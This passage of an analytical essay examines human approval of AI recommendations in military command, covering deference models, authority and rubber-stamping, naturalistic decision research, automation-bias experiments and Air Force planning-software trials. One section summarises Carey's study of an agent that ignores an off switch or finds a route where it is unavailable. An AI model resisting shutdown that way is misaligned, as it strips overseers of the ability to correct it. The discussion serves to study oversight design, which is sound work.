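If the assistant always asks, a person on version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code has an average payoff of −1, and a person on version 2.0 should agree. The expected payoff is then 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which can crash an old computer. If the assistant could tell the person which code it has, the person could decide every case correctly, and the expected payoff would be 2.

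Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer to the human if its information adds nothing to the human's, and never needs to ask if the human's information adds nothing to its own. Between these extremes there is no simple trend, because giving the human more information can make the best agent ask less often, as can letting the two exchange a few short messages. A commander who sees only the agent's map may still know something the agent doesn't, such as how many casualties are acceptable for the crossing. If the designers have also given the agent that information, the commander's approval adds nothing in this model.

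But this conclusion assumes that the designers programmed the agent correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an off switch is there for when the other safeguards have failed, including the agent's own idea of what people want. In one of his games, the agent has a 10 percent chance of containing a sign error that makes a disastrous action look excellent. Half the time the action really is disastrous and lowers the game's value by 50, so the error reduces the expected value by 2.5, more than the human can make up elsewhere. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects to do better by ignoring it.

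The switch becomes useful again if engineers hard-wire the agent to obey it, and the human can then get an expected value of 0.9. But this fails if the agent finds a route on which the switch is never available. Carey also tried rewarding the agent for shutting down, but if the reward is large enough, the agent shuts down even when it is working properly.

I think Carey's argument implies that approval in a command system should be a physical or software lock on the order itself that the agent cannot open, rather than something the agent chooses to seek.

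### The right to decide and control of the decision

Even a lock that works perfectly guarantees only that someone must approve. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who knows little about the options will accept a well-informed subordinate's proposal if their aims are close enough, because choosing something else could turn out worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

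Suppose a commander's ideal plan is worth 100 and the software's top-ranked plan is worth 80 to the commander on average. The commander has enough time to find the ideal plan in 20 percent of cases, and in the rest the software has a plan 90 percent of the time. The expected value is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 80 = 77.6. The software's plan goes ahead in 72 percent of cases, although the commander has the right to decide every case. If a heavier workload cuts the 20 percent to 5 percent, the software's share rises to about 86 percent with no change in the rules.

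Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency as two causes of rubber-stamping. In their model, a superior with less time checks a proposal less carefully, and doesn't check it at all if the subordinate's aims are close enough to the superior's own. Rubber-stamping can therefore be the best choice for someone who has no time to learn more, and not always a sign of laziness, but the approval then doesn't protect anyone.

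The number of plans a commander rejects is a poor measure of who is in control. A commander who approves 98 percent of the software's plans may be getting excellent plans or may not be reading them. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring control by how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that subordinates stop proposing what they expect superiors to reject. Software trained on past approvals could similarly omit plans that the commander would reject.

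In their model, which was written for people, keeping formal authority has a drawback because subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. This does not apply to a planning program, which searches just as thoroughly however often the commander rejects its plans. In this respect, a commander loses less by keeping the final say over a machine than over a staff officer.

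Aghion and Tirole also describe what they call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate goes ahead without permission and the superior can stop the work later, at some loss. The superior should step in only when the loss from continuing is greater than the loss from stopping. This resembles having a human on the loop, and it suits a supply convoy, which can turn around, but not a missile, which nobody can call back after a certain point.

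### Finding out the rates

None of these models shows whether a particular reviewer is worth having, because that depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. With the figures in the first example, approval saves 5.1 if the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and loses 0.4 if the reviewer catches 5 percent. Researchers can measure such rates. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports a US Army study in which people looked for soldiers in photographs shown for less than a second. Their error rate was 27 percent when the automated aid was wrong and 13 percent when it was right. These figures don't apply to reviewing plans for a battalion.

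An army could plant wrong recommendations in an exercise and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 39 to 78 percent, which puts the saving between 3 and 6.9. Narrowing that range takes many more trials. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Errors that the reviewer and the machine would both make are the hardest to plant, because the exercise's designers may not know about them either.

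The machine's error rate is harder to measure when it proposes plans than when it interprets photographs. A commander carries out one plan and never sees how the rejected one would have gone, so a correct rejection and a mistaken one can look the same afterwards.

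## How experienced commanders are observed to decide

In the 1980s, psychologists began to study how people such as fire officers, nurses, pilots and naval commanders make hard decisions at work. This research, called naturalistic decision making, found that they seldom compare options, whereas every calculation for the river crossing compares the north with the south. Klein (2008), one of its founders, writes in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that people in the field didn't estimate probabilities and utilities for different courses of action. Decision support systems built on formal theory hadn't improved their decisions, and they found such tools cumbersome and irrelevant to their work. The US Army paid for some of the early research, and the Navy became interested after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

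*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), the book that established the field, includes a chapter arguing that classical decision theory is an inappropriate standard for evaluating and aiding most human decisions. This is a stronger claim than that people don't follow the theory, because the theory could describe commanders badly and still be good advice for them.

### Recognizing a type of situation

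Klein's own account is the recognition-primed decision model, which he and his colleagues based on interviews with fireground commanders about recent, difficult incidents. It has four steps:

1. The commander asks whether the situation is familiar, drawing on patterns learned from experience. If it isn't, the commander looks for more information and tries again.
2. A familiar pattern tells the commander which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are plausible and what people typically do in such a case.
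3. If events don't match those expectations, the commander goes back and reassesses the situation.
4. Otherwise the commander imagines carrying out the typical action. If it would work, the commander adopts it. If it would almost work, the commander amends it, and if it would fail, the commander imagines the next most typical action.

At the river, an experienced commander might see vehicles near the northern site, recognize the pattern of an enemy guarding the shorter route, and think of crossing in the south. The commander imagines the move, notices that the southern lane is too narrow for the bridging trucks, sends engineers ahead to widen it, and gives the order. The southern crossing also scores higher in the table, 58 to 48, but the commander never rated the northern one. If a drone then finds tanks in the south, where an enemy following this pattern would have hardly any, the commander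 has to start again.

The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Klein considers the model a blend of intuition and analysis. Recognition alone would be too risky because it sometimes suggests a flawed action, and deliberation alone would be too slow for a fire that grows exponentially.

Recognition accounted for roughly 80 to 90 percent of the decisions in the fireground interviews. Klein and his colleagues also tested the model's prediction that an experienced person's first idea is usually satisfactory, and found that the first moves chess players thought of were much better than chance. Chess is a favorable case, though, because its rules never change and players often suffer the consequences of a bad move within minutes.

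### Fourteen incidents at sea

The best-known military data come from *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993). In semi-structured interviews, 31 experienced members of the US Navy went back through real incidents involving air defense on Aegis cruisers. The interviews yielded 14 incidents containing 183 decisions.

Of these decisions, 103 were about what was happening rather than what to do. The officers made all of them either by matching features of the situation to types they knew or by building a story that explained the facts. When they chose a course of action, they generated 95 percent of the options by recognition and compared several options in only 5 percent of the decisions.

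In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) break down the same research differently. Commanders selected 94 percent of their actions by recognizing which tactic applied under the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a ship may use force. Much of this apparent intuition therefore consisted of finding the right response in a set prepared earlier. That is fairly close to following a policy in the decision-theory sense, although the person still has to recognize the state.

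The percentages are less reliable than they look. At most 80 of the 183 decisions concerned courses of action, so 5 percent means about four cases, and decisions from the same incident aren't independent. The percentages also depend on how a decision is defined. Klein counts any commitment to a course of action where plausible alternatives existed, even if the person never identified them. This definition is reasonable for studying experts, but it guarantees that many decisions will involve no comparison. A researcher who counted only deliberate choices between options would find comparison in a larger share of decisions from the same interviews.

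Interviews also depend on memory. An officer may have briefly considered another option and forgotten it, and knowing how the incident ended can make the story tidier. Recognition is partly unconscious, so researchers have to infer it from the officer's account. Above all, an interview can't show that a decision was good, because nobody knows what would have happened under an option the officer never considered.

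Simulations avoid some of these problems because researchers can watch decisions as people make them. Pascual and Henderson studied British command staff in controlled simulations. *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (Thunholm, 2000), a Swedish paper on military planning, reports their finding that officers used different strategies, but most often naturalistic ones.

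### Planning around one course of action

An army staff usually has more time than a ship's crew under attack, and army manuals require it to compare alternatives. John Schmitt, a former US Marine captain, describes in ShadowBox Training's *RPD* how his colleagues turned this into a ritual, with an unwritten rule that the preferred plan should be the middle one presented. Once, the battalion commander chose the deliberately crazy alternative, thinking it would surprise the enemy, and the unit did poorly in the exercise.

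Peter Thunholm, a Swedish officer and psychologist, asked when officers make up their minds. In *Beslutsprocesser i tidskritiska tillämpningar* (2001), he reports that only 2 to 9 percent said they decided at the point the method prescribes, and that 15 to 50 percent had decided while they were still analyzing the situation, before the formal comparison.

Schmitt and Klein therefore proposed a planning method in which the commander sketches one course of action early and the staff tests and improves it. When a US Army laboratory tried it with a brigade staff in 2003, participants estimated that it took at least 30 percent less time than the standard process. Thunholm liked the approach but argued that officers have few chances to learn to recognize real battles, that the method does little against groupthink, and that it treats a description of what planners do as a rule for what they should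 do.

His own method, Planning Under Time-pressure, is meant to correct these faults. The commander first draws the intended end result on a map. After assessing the situation, the commander and staff sketch at least one rough solution, preferably several, before developing one in full. They then wargame it, ideally against someone who didn't help write it, and issue detailed orders only for the first step.

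*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarizes two experiments that compared the model with the Swedish Army's planning method. The army's method had 21 steps before the staff wrote any orders, and officers learned to prepare three fairly detailed plans of their own. Officers decided significantly faster with the new model. The measured quality of their decisions was the same on average in one experiment and higher in the other, and the officers were also more confident.

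These results are better evidence than interviews are that staffs can skip the full comparison without producing worse plans. But Thunholm designed the method he was testing, and he had noted in 2000 that experts don't agree on what makes a tactical decision good. His method also encourages staffs to come up with several rough ideas, so the experiments don't show that the first idea is enough. Sweden has adopted the method, but Wallin notes in *Rethinking Military Planning* that staffs use it mainly at lower tactical levels.

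Thunholm also advises against putting subjective probabilities on uncertain events, because officers generally lack the experience to set them meaningfully. In his method, they list the uncertainties instead, and a commander might deal with these by holding troops in reserve. This avoids false precision but still requires a judgement about risk, because a commander who holds back a third of the force has in effect decided that trouble is likely or serious enough to justify a weaker attack.

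### Clausewitz and Boyd

Officers who distrust formal models often cite Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) gives three reasons why Clausewitz rejected fixed rules based on material factors. Troop numbers don't measure courage, the will to fight or the commander's ability. The enemy reacts, which makes the effects of any action uncertain. And much of the information in war is unreliable or wrong. Clausewitz therefore thought theory should educate a commander's judgement rather than supply a formula. He still considered superior numbers at the decisive point the most common element in victory.

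Gallitelli's main example of the error is the Vietnam War, in which the US Defense Department under Robert McNamara used counts of enemy dead to measure progress. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of the enemy's determination.

Decision theory has a place for each of the factors Clausewitz raises, so his objections don't refute it. Game theory covers the enemy's reaction, belief updating allows for false reports, and courage affects the probability that an attack succeeds. But nobody can measure most of these factors well. Unless a staff guesses how much courage each side has, its table in effect assumes that both have the same amount.

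Clausewitz valued what he called *coup d'œil*, the quick recognition of a truth that the mind would ordinarily miss or see only after long study. This sounds very much like Klein's model, which Athens used in *Unravelling the Mystery of Coup d'Oeil* to examine commanders' decisions in battle.

John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot, developed his cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to explain air combat. A pilot who goes through it faster than the opponent changes the situation before the opponent can respond to it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* explains that Boyd's central step is orientation, in which a person interprets observations using culture, experience, training and analysis. People often leave this out and reduce the cycle to advice to be quick. The article also places Clausewitz's quick recognition in orientation rather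 than in the decision. More than half of the decisions in the naval interviews were about understanding the situation, which fits this emphasis.

Boyd's cycle is a way of describing a fight, not a measured result, and a commander can't use it to work out how much accuracy to give up for speed. The drone calculation at the river can be used for this because it weighs the value of a report against what would be lost by waiting for it.

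### Deciding this way and deciding badly

Decision analysts can accept nearly all of these observations and still object that they don't show people deciding well. Morrison and colleagues describe tests in which experienced naval teams faced crowded, ambiguous scenarios. Some teams kept their initial assessment of a threat regardless of new information. Others judged an aircraft by old intelligence or by the outcome of unrelated events. Teams also confused track 7003 with track 7033 and remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one. In Klein's model, a commander should reassess the situation when an expectation fails, but people who have settled on a pattern can explain away facts that don't fit.

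Comparing options takes time, so under decision theory it can be better to satisfice, or accept the first workable plan. Suppose an experienced commander's first plan is worth 58 points, and the delay from developing an alternative would lose 5 points. The alternative is equally likely to be worth 48 or 64, so it would add 6 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 3. That is less than the 5 points lost to delay, so the commander should go ahead with the first plan. A novice whose first plan is worth only 40 would gain 8 or 24 points from the same alternative, an average of 16, and should develop it.

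This supports those who defend the longer planning process for inexperienced officers. *The 7-Step Model*, a US study of Army planning, argues that future enemies may use unfamiliar tactics and that the Army keeps promoting officers into posts that are new to them. It recommends teaching junior leaders the full process and also adopting Schmitt and Klein's method. Marr (2001) defends analytical planning even for brigades and battalions in battle, where critics consider it too slow.

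### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, spent years discussing this disagreement with Klein. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on whether the surroundings are regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and whether the person has had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that feeling confident is not a reliable sign of being right, so the higher confidence in Thunholm's experiments is weak evidence for his method.

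Firefighting and medicine meet the conditions fairly well. Kahneman and Klein also class warfare, like poker, as highly regular despite being very uncertain, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. But a poker player can play thousands of hands and see most of the results within minutes, while real combat, as Thunholm points out, is so rare that even experienced officers seldom have expert knowledge of leading it.

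Applying the two conditions to particular command decisions gives a mixed picture:

| Decision | Do cues predict the result? | Does the commander soon find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a supply route | Mostly, until the enemy learns the pattern | Usually within hours |
| Identifying an aircraft | Well for common types | Often for airliners, rarely for attackers |
| Positioning a battalion | Well for terrain and timing, less so for the enemy | In exercises, though the opponent is only playing a part |
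| Predicting an enemy's next campaign | Poorly | Months later, if at all |

Exercises can supply much of the missing practice, but they can also teach crews to overestimate threats. Suppose nine in ten attacking aircraft and one in twenty airliners fly in a certain way. In an exercise where half the aircraft are attackers, an aircraft flying that way is hostile with a probability of about 95 percent. In peacetime traffic with one attacker per thousand aircraft, the probability is under 2 percent. A crew trained in the exercise would recognize the pattern correctly but greatly overestimate the chance that the aircraft was hostile. A program that multiplies the probabilities would avoid this error, provided somebody gave it the right proportion of attackers.

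### Tools for recognizing and tools for ranking

A program that ranks courses of action, such as a weighted decision matrix, supports a comparison that few of these commanders seem to make. The ranking may also come after the commander has settled on a plan. This could be one reason field users didn't adopt the early formal tools, although clumsy software is another.

Morrison and colleagues built a decision support system for the Navy that was meant to help officers recognize situations while leaving as many of the decisions as possible to them. One display showed how an aircraft's altitude and distance had changed over time, along with the weapon ranges of both the aircraft and the ship. Another showed the planned responses and the time available for each. A third listed the assumptions behind the current assessment and the evidence for and against it, so that officers would consider other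 explanations.

Eight expert teams each worked through two scenarios with the system and two without it. With it, they identified significantly more of the important aircraft and ships early and midway through the scenarios, but about as many by the end. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats when they had the system. It made no difference to how many aircraft they warned or targeted with radar, which may reflect sensible restraint by the teams in a peacekeeping mission.

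The researchers compared the system with the Navy's existing displays, so the study doesn't show that helping people recognize situations works better than ranking their options. They also couldn't measure what each display contributed. One module did some of the matching for officers, using colored squares to show how closely an aircraft resembled known threats. Officers disliked it, and the designers dropped it.

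Software can also help with the last step of Klein's model by simulating the plan a commander has in mind, as Deep Green's simulator was meant to do. A ranking would then be most useful as a check on that plan. If the commander has settled on the northern crossing but the program ranks another option higher, it could show which probability or utility would have to change for the northern crossing to be the better choice, so the commander would know which judgement to reconsider.

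Kahneman and Klein's conditions are also a useful test for an autonomous agent that has learned by trial and error to match situations with actions. A simulator can give the agent far more practice than any officer gets, with immediate feedback, but the agent learns the simulator's regularities, and a real enemy may not follow them.

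## Experiments with advised humans and with planning software

Experiments can show whether a machine's advice improved a commander's decision, which interviews can't. The experimenter records a person's own answer, gives advice that is right or wrong at random, and sees whether the answer changes. Experimenters can then measure automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. They can also look for algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even where it is the more reliable guide.

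### Friend or enemy

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practiced on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough to check their answer against a guide. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

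In eight of the nine conditions, the cadet gave a first answer, received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep the answer or change it. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. In the ninth condition, the cadet received no advice and the first answer was final.

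The cadets were compared with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022 for an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). To match the cadets, Kahn and colleagues included only people from that study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

The earlier study found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little and leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate what they know. The result for the most knowledgeable group is probably based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

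These are the results for cadets and the matched public in the easier rounds with AI advice:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer to follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues call the second row automation bias and the third row algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and equally prone to algorithm aversion.

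### What the percentages count

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures are shares of all counted trials, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could be misled. Kahn and colleagues also estimated how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and background in AI. The rate was 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3), so cadets were still misled about half as often.

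The approval rule depends on how many wrong recommendations would get past a reviewer, and even the 8.3 percent figure doesn't measure that. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI would keep the wrong answer without counting as biased. During practice, cadets were right 77 percent of the time. If their first answers in the test were equally good, about 23 percent would have been wrong before any advice arrived. With the 8 percent whom the AI misled added, roughly three in ten wrong recommendations would have ended in a wrong identification.

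The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues describe keeping only trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the table seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice. It has 516 trials, close to the 524 or so expected from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions. The filter would have left only about half as many. The 229 cases therefore probably include many in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change.

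The nearly identical 44.4 and 45.1 percent could conceal a large difference between the cadets and the public. A rough correction counts only the trials in which right advice followed a wrong first answer. If half of the cadets' 516 trials (258) contained right advice and 23 percent of first answers were wrong, about 59 answers needed correcting. Cadets switched to the right answer in 29 trials, so they rejected the correction about half the time. The public scored only 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two options. The same calculation gives about 382 answers in need of correction, of which 78 were corrected, so the public rejected right advice about four times in five. These estimates are loose because time pressure probably made first answers worse than in practice.

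Rejecting the advice may not have been a mistake. The AI was right half the time, while the average cadet was right 77 percent of the time in practice. A cadet who knew this would have done best to ignore the AI. Kahn and colleagues accept that a cadet may have kept an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

The same problem affects accounts from real cockpits. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a pilot in earlier tests of AI assistants in fighter jets switched one off because he was convinced that it would endanger him. Whether this was algorithm aversion or good judgement depends on whether the assistant was more reliable than he was.

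### Why cadets resisted wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' lower automation bias. West Point teaches all its cadets the basics of AI, and they scored 0.41 on an index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public. But in the statistical model, none of AI background, practice scores or attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something about the cadets seems to have reduced their bias, but the study's measure of AI knowledge doesn't capture it, and Kahn and colleagues concede that they can't prove training was the cause.

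The cadets also took the survey in May 2025, three years after the public, so they had more time to get used to AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because identifying an aircraft from its wings doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is a good argument about the task but a weaker one about trust in the adviser. The cadets were 72 percent men, compared with 43 percent of the public sample, and all attended the same American academy. They earned a small course bonus for taking part, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey. American students surveyed in the same month would have made a better comparison group.

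Cadets responded more to how well tested the adviser was said to be than to whether it was an AI or a human. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. They did so in 6.5 percent of cases with an AI adviser and 6.1 percent with a human one. The matched members of the public hardly reacted to either difference.

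Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible when the description is true. In this experiment, the adviser described as "extensively tested" was wrong just as often as the other one, so the description was no guide to accuracy. The cadets couldn't have known that, and an officer who reads the same phrase in a vendor's brochure can't know whether the system is more accurate.

The experiment also covers only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer, so Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Errors of omission may matter more in planning. If the software has no record of the village at the southern crossing, it will give the commander no warning to accept or reject.

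There is little comparable evidence about senior officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint design, randomly varying several features of a described system to estimate how much each affected trust. Technical, operational and oversight considerations all shaped the officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members generally question the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-peer enemy. Both findings concern stated trust, and an officer who expresses doubts in a survey may still accept a recommendation when tired. Only an experiment that records decisions can show how often this happens.

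### When a team does worse than its better member

A well-calibrated adviser and a careful officer don't necessarily work well together. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Teams also tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

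Suppose, for example, that software answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time and an officer 70 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They are both right in 63 percent of cases and both wrong in 3 percent. They disagree in the other 34 percent, and in those cases the software is right about four times in five. If the officer settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the team is right 63 + 17 = 80 percent of the time, which is better than the officer alone but worse than the software alone.

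To beat the software, the officer has to settle more than 79 percent of the disagreements correctly. This requires knowing when the software is likely to fail, which is a different skill from answering the question. For example, an officer who knows that the software misidentifies aircraft in haze can overrule it in haze and follow it otherwise.

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used systems much weaker than today's, so the average loss may not apply now. But the threshold in the example rises as software improves. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, the same officer would have to settle about 98 percent of the disagreements correctly to improve on the software alone.

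Military planning differs from these experiments because it seldom has a single right answer. Software can still help if it finds a plan that the staff would have missed, but it can also hurt if the staff spends its time checking bad plans.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force began comparing planning software with its own personnel in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), held in an unclassified facility in Las Vegas. People made the final decisions, unlike in wargames where language models play the commanders. Each trial covered a small part of command and control, which the Air Force divides into 52 specific choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

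DASH 2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon to destroy a target. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to build their tools. They tested the tools in 45-minute simulations of an air attack, and battle managers often sat beside the developers and told them what to fix. The battle managers could use Army missile defenses, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities as well as aircraft. Several found this difficult because they had little training with the other services' systems.

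Major General Robert Claude, who works on the program, told reporters that the human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). That makes the software about 120 times as fast at delivering a set of plans, or about 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure of sixteen times. The ratio depends on which steps are timed, and none of these figures measures the time needed to produce a plan that somebody is willing to carry out.

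The two official accounts also seem to differ on the quality of the software's plans. In the Air Force's press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Claude told reporters that the plans weren't necessarily completely viable. His example, reported in The War Zone, was a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud, which can interfere with the sensor.

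Both accounts can be true, because the staff's plans may have contained just as many errors. But even if the error rates are equal, the person who approves the plans has more to check when the software writes ten than when the staff write three. If checking one plan takes two minutes, checking all ten takes 20, longer than the 16 minutes the staff needed to write their three. That comparison isn't entirely fair to the staff, since their 16 minutes may have included some checking. An officer who checks the software's plans in order and stops at the first good one will usually need much less than 20 minutes.

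Checking recommendations in order works well only if their errors are independent. One DASH 2 tool produced valid recommendations about 70 percent of the time. If each recommendation failed independently, the chance that the first three were all invalid would be 0.3³, or under 3 percent. But according to Henley, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations to more than 90 percent, so at least two-thirds of the errors had one cause. A program that does not account for cloud will make the same mistake in plan after plan on a cloudy day, so moving to the next plan on the list helps little.

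The number of options is also a problem. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. According to Ohlund, the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. Battle managers cannot read 300 solutions under fire, so the ranking determines which ones they consider. The share of valid solutions among all 300 therefore matters less to the user than whether the top three are valid and whether the commander would have ranked them highest.

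### 97 percent against 48

DASH 3, in the fall of 2025, moved from picking weapons to generating whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. He also reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

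This difference is large, and it goes in the opposite direction from Claude's warning a few months earlier. But it compares the best tool with typical human performance, and picking the best of several tools after the test somewhat overstates how good that tool is. If seven tools each had a true rate of 80 percent and each produced 30 plans, the highest score would average about 90 percent. Luck of this kind can't explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 percent, but it could explain part of it. Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores or the number of plans.

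Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The Air Force had deliberately pushed the participants beyond their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and performance data.

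The people and the software both received about 20 pages of background, including the commander's intent and tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. People forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure, but the software did not. The developers of the best tool had also cleaned up the tables and translated the written guidance into a form it could use. The 97 percent therefore reflects both the software and several people's preparation. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat at least some of that work whenever the data changed.

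The result still matters, because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems, and a tool that stores every missile's range would help them. But the trial doesn't show how the software would compare with an experienced staff that had trained for the problem and was using its own data.

The Air Force scored the plans itself. Henley doesn't name the scorers, define "viable and tactically valid", or say whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. That last detail matters because a polished, complete plan from a machine may look more valid than an officer's hurried notes with the same content. A clerk could easily hide the source by putting all the plans into one format before scoring.

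Weather had caused the error that Claude described after DASH 2, and DASH 3 only partly tested whether developers had fixed it. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the people running the trial added its effects by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight would be late. Rerouting aircraft after such an announcement doesn't show that a tool would use a forecast to identify when cloud will block an infrared sensor.

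Organizers watched for hallucinations, meaning outputs that were made up or didn't fit the question, and saw none. Basing the tools on a fixed set of documents probably helped. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, was skeptical at first but came to see some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a starting point. Her description suggests using the outputs as drafts, but the scores don't measure how much work a draft still needs. A plan that fails the viability test might take a minute to repair, which could be far less work than a passing plan still needs.

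Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### The trials of 2026

The Air Force next connected several tools in a two-week trial called MASH in May 2026. One program identified what the force could do about a target, a second matched weapons to those actions, and a third built full courses of action around the matches. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends showed a significant acceleration, though the data analysis was still under way. He gave no figures for viability.

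To be equally reliable, a chain of tools needs higher accuracy at each step than a single tool does. If each of three programs is right 97 percent of the time and any error spoils the result, the chain is right about 91 percent of the time (0.97³). If each program is right 90 percent of the time, the chain is right about 73 percent of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody checks the results between programs. A person who checks the list of weapons before the last program starts could catch some errors.

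Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager at the trial, recalled that one task had taken him 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that he completed five or six with the tool (Henley, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*). Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since he had spent the week on such problems. The Air Force could separate the effect of the tool from that of practice by having some crews start with the tool and others without it.

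The participants in MASH also evaluated the software, telling developers who sat behind them what was wrong with it. This is a good way to improve a tool quickly but a poor test of how it will perform for new users, because by the second week the developers have adjusted it to these participants and scenarios.

In July 2026, a member of the Space Force led the crew in another DASH trial. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports no speed or viability figures for it. The designers changed the rules of engagement during the scenarios, and Ohlund said the trial focused on game theory and on trade-offs with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to a commander's real decisions than matching a weapon to a target, but they are harder to score because the right answer depends on the commander's utilities.

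The Air Force is also considering a smaller role for people. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a human-on-the-loop arrangement in which the computer makes, sorts and sequences all the recommendations, and a person then makes "some final decisions". By the usual definitions, that person is still in the loop if they have to approve everything, and is on the loop only if the other decisions go ahead by default. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the squadron that hosts the trials, told SIGNAL Media that a human would always be the final decision-maker.

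### From a viable plan to a good decision

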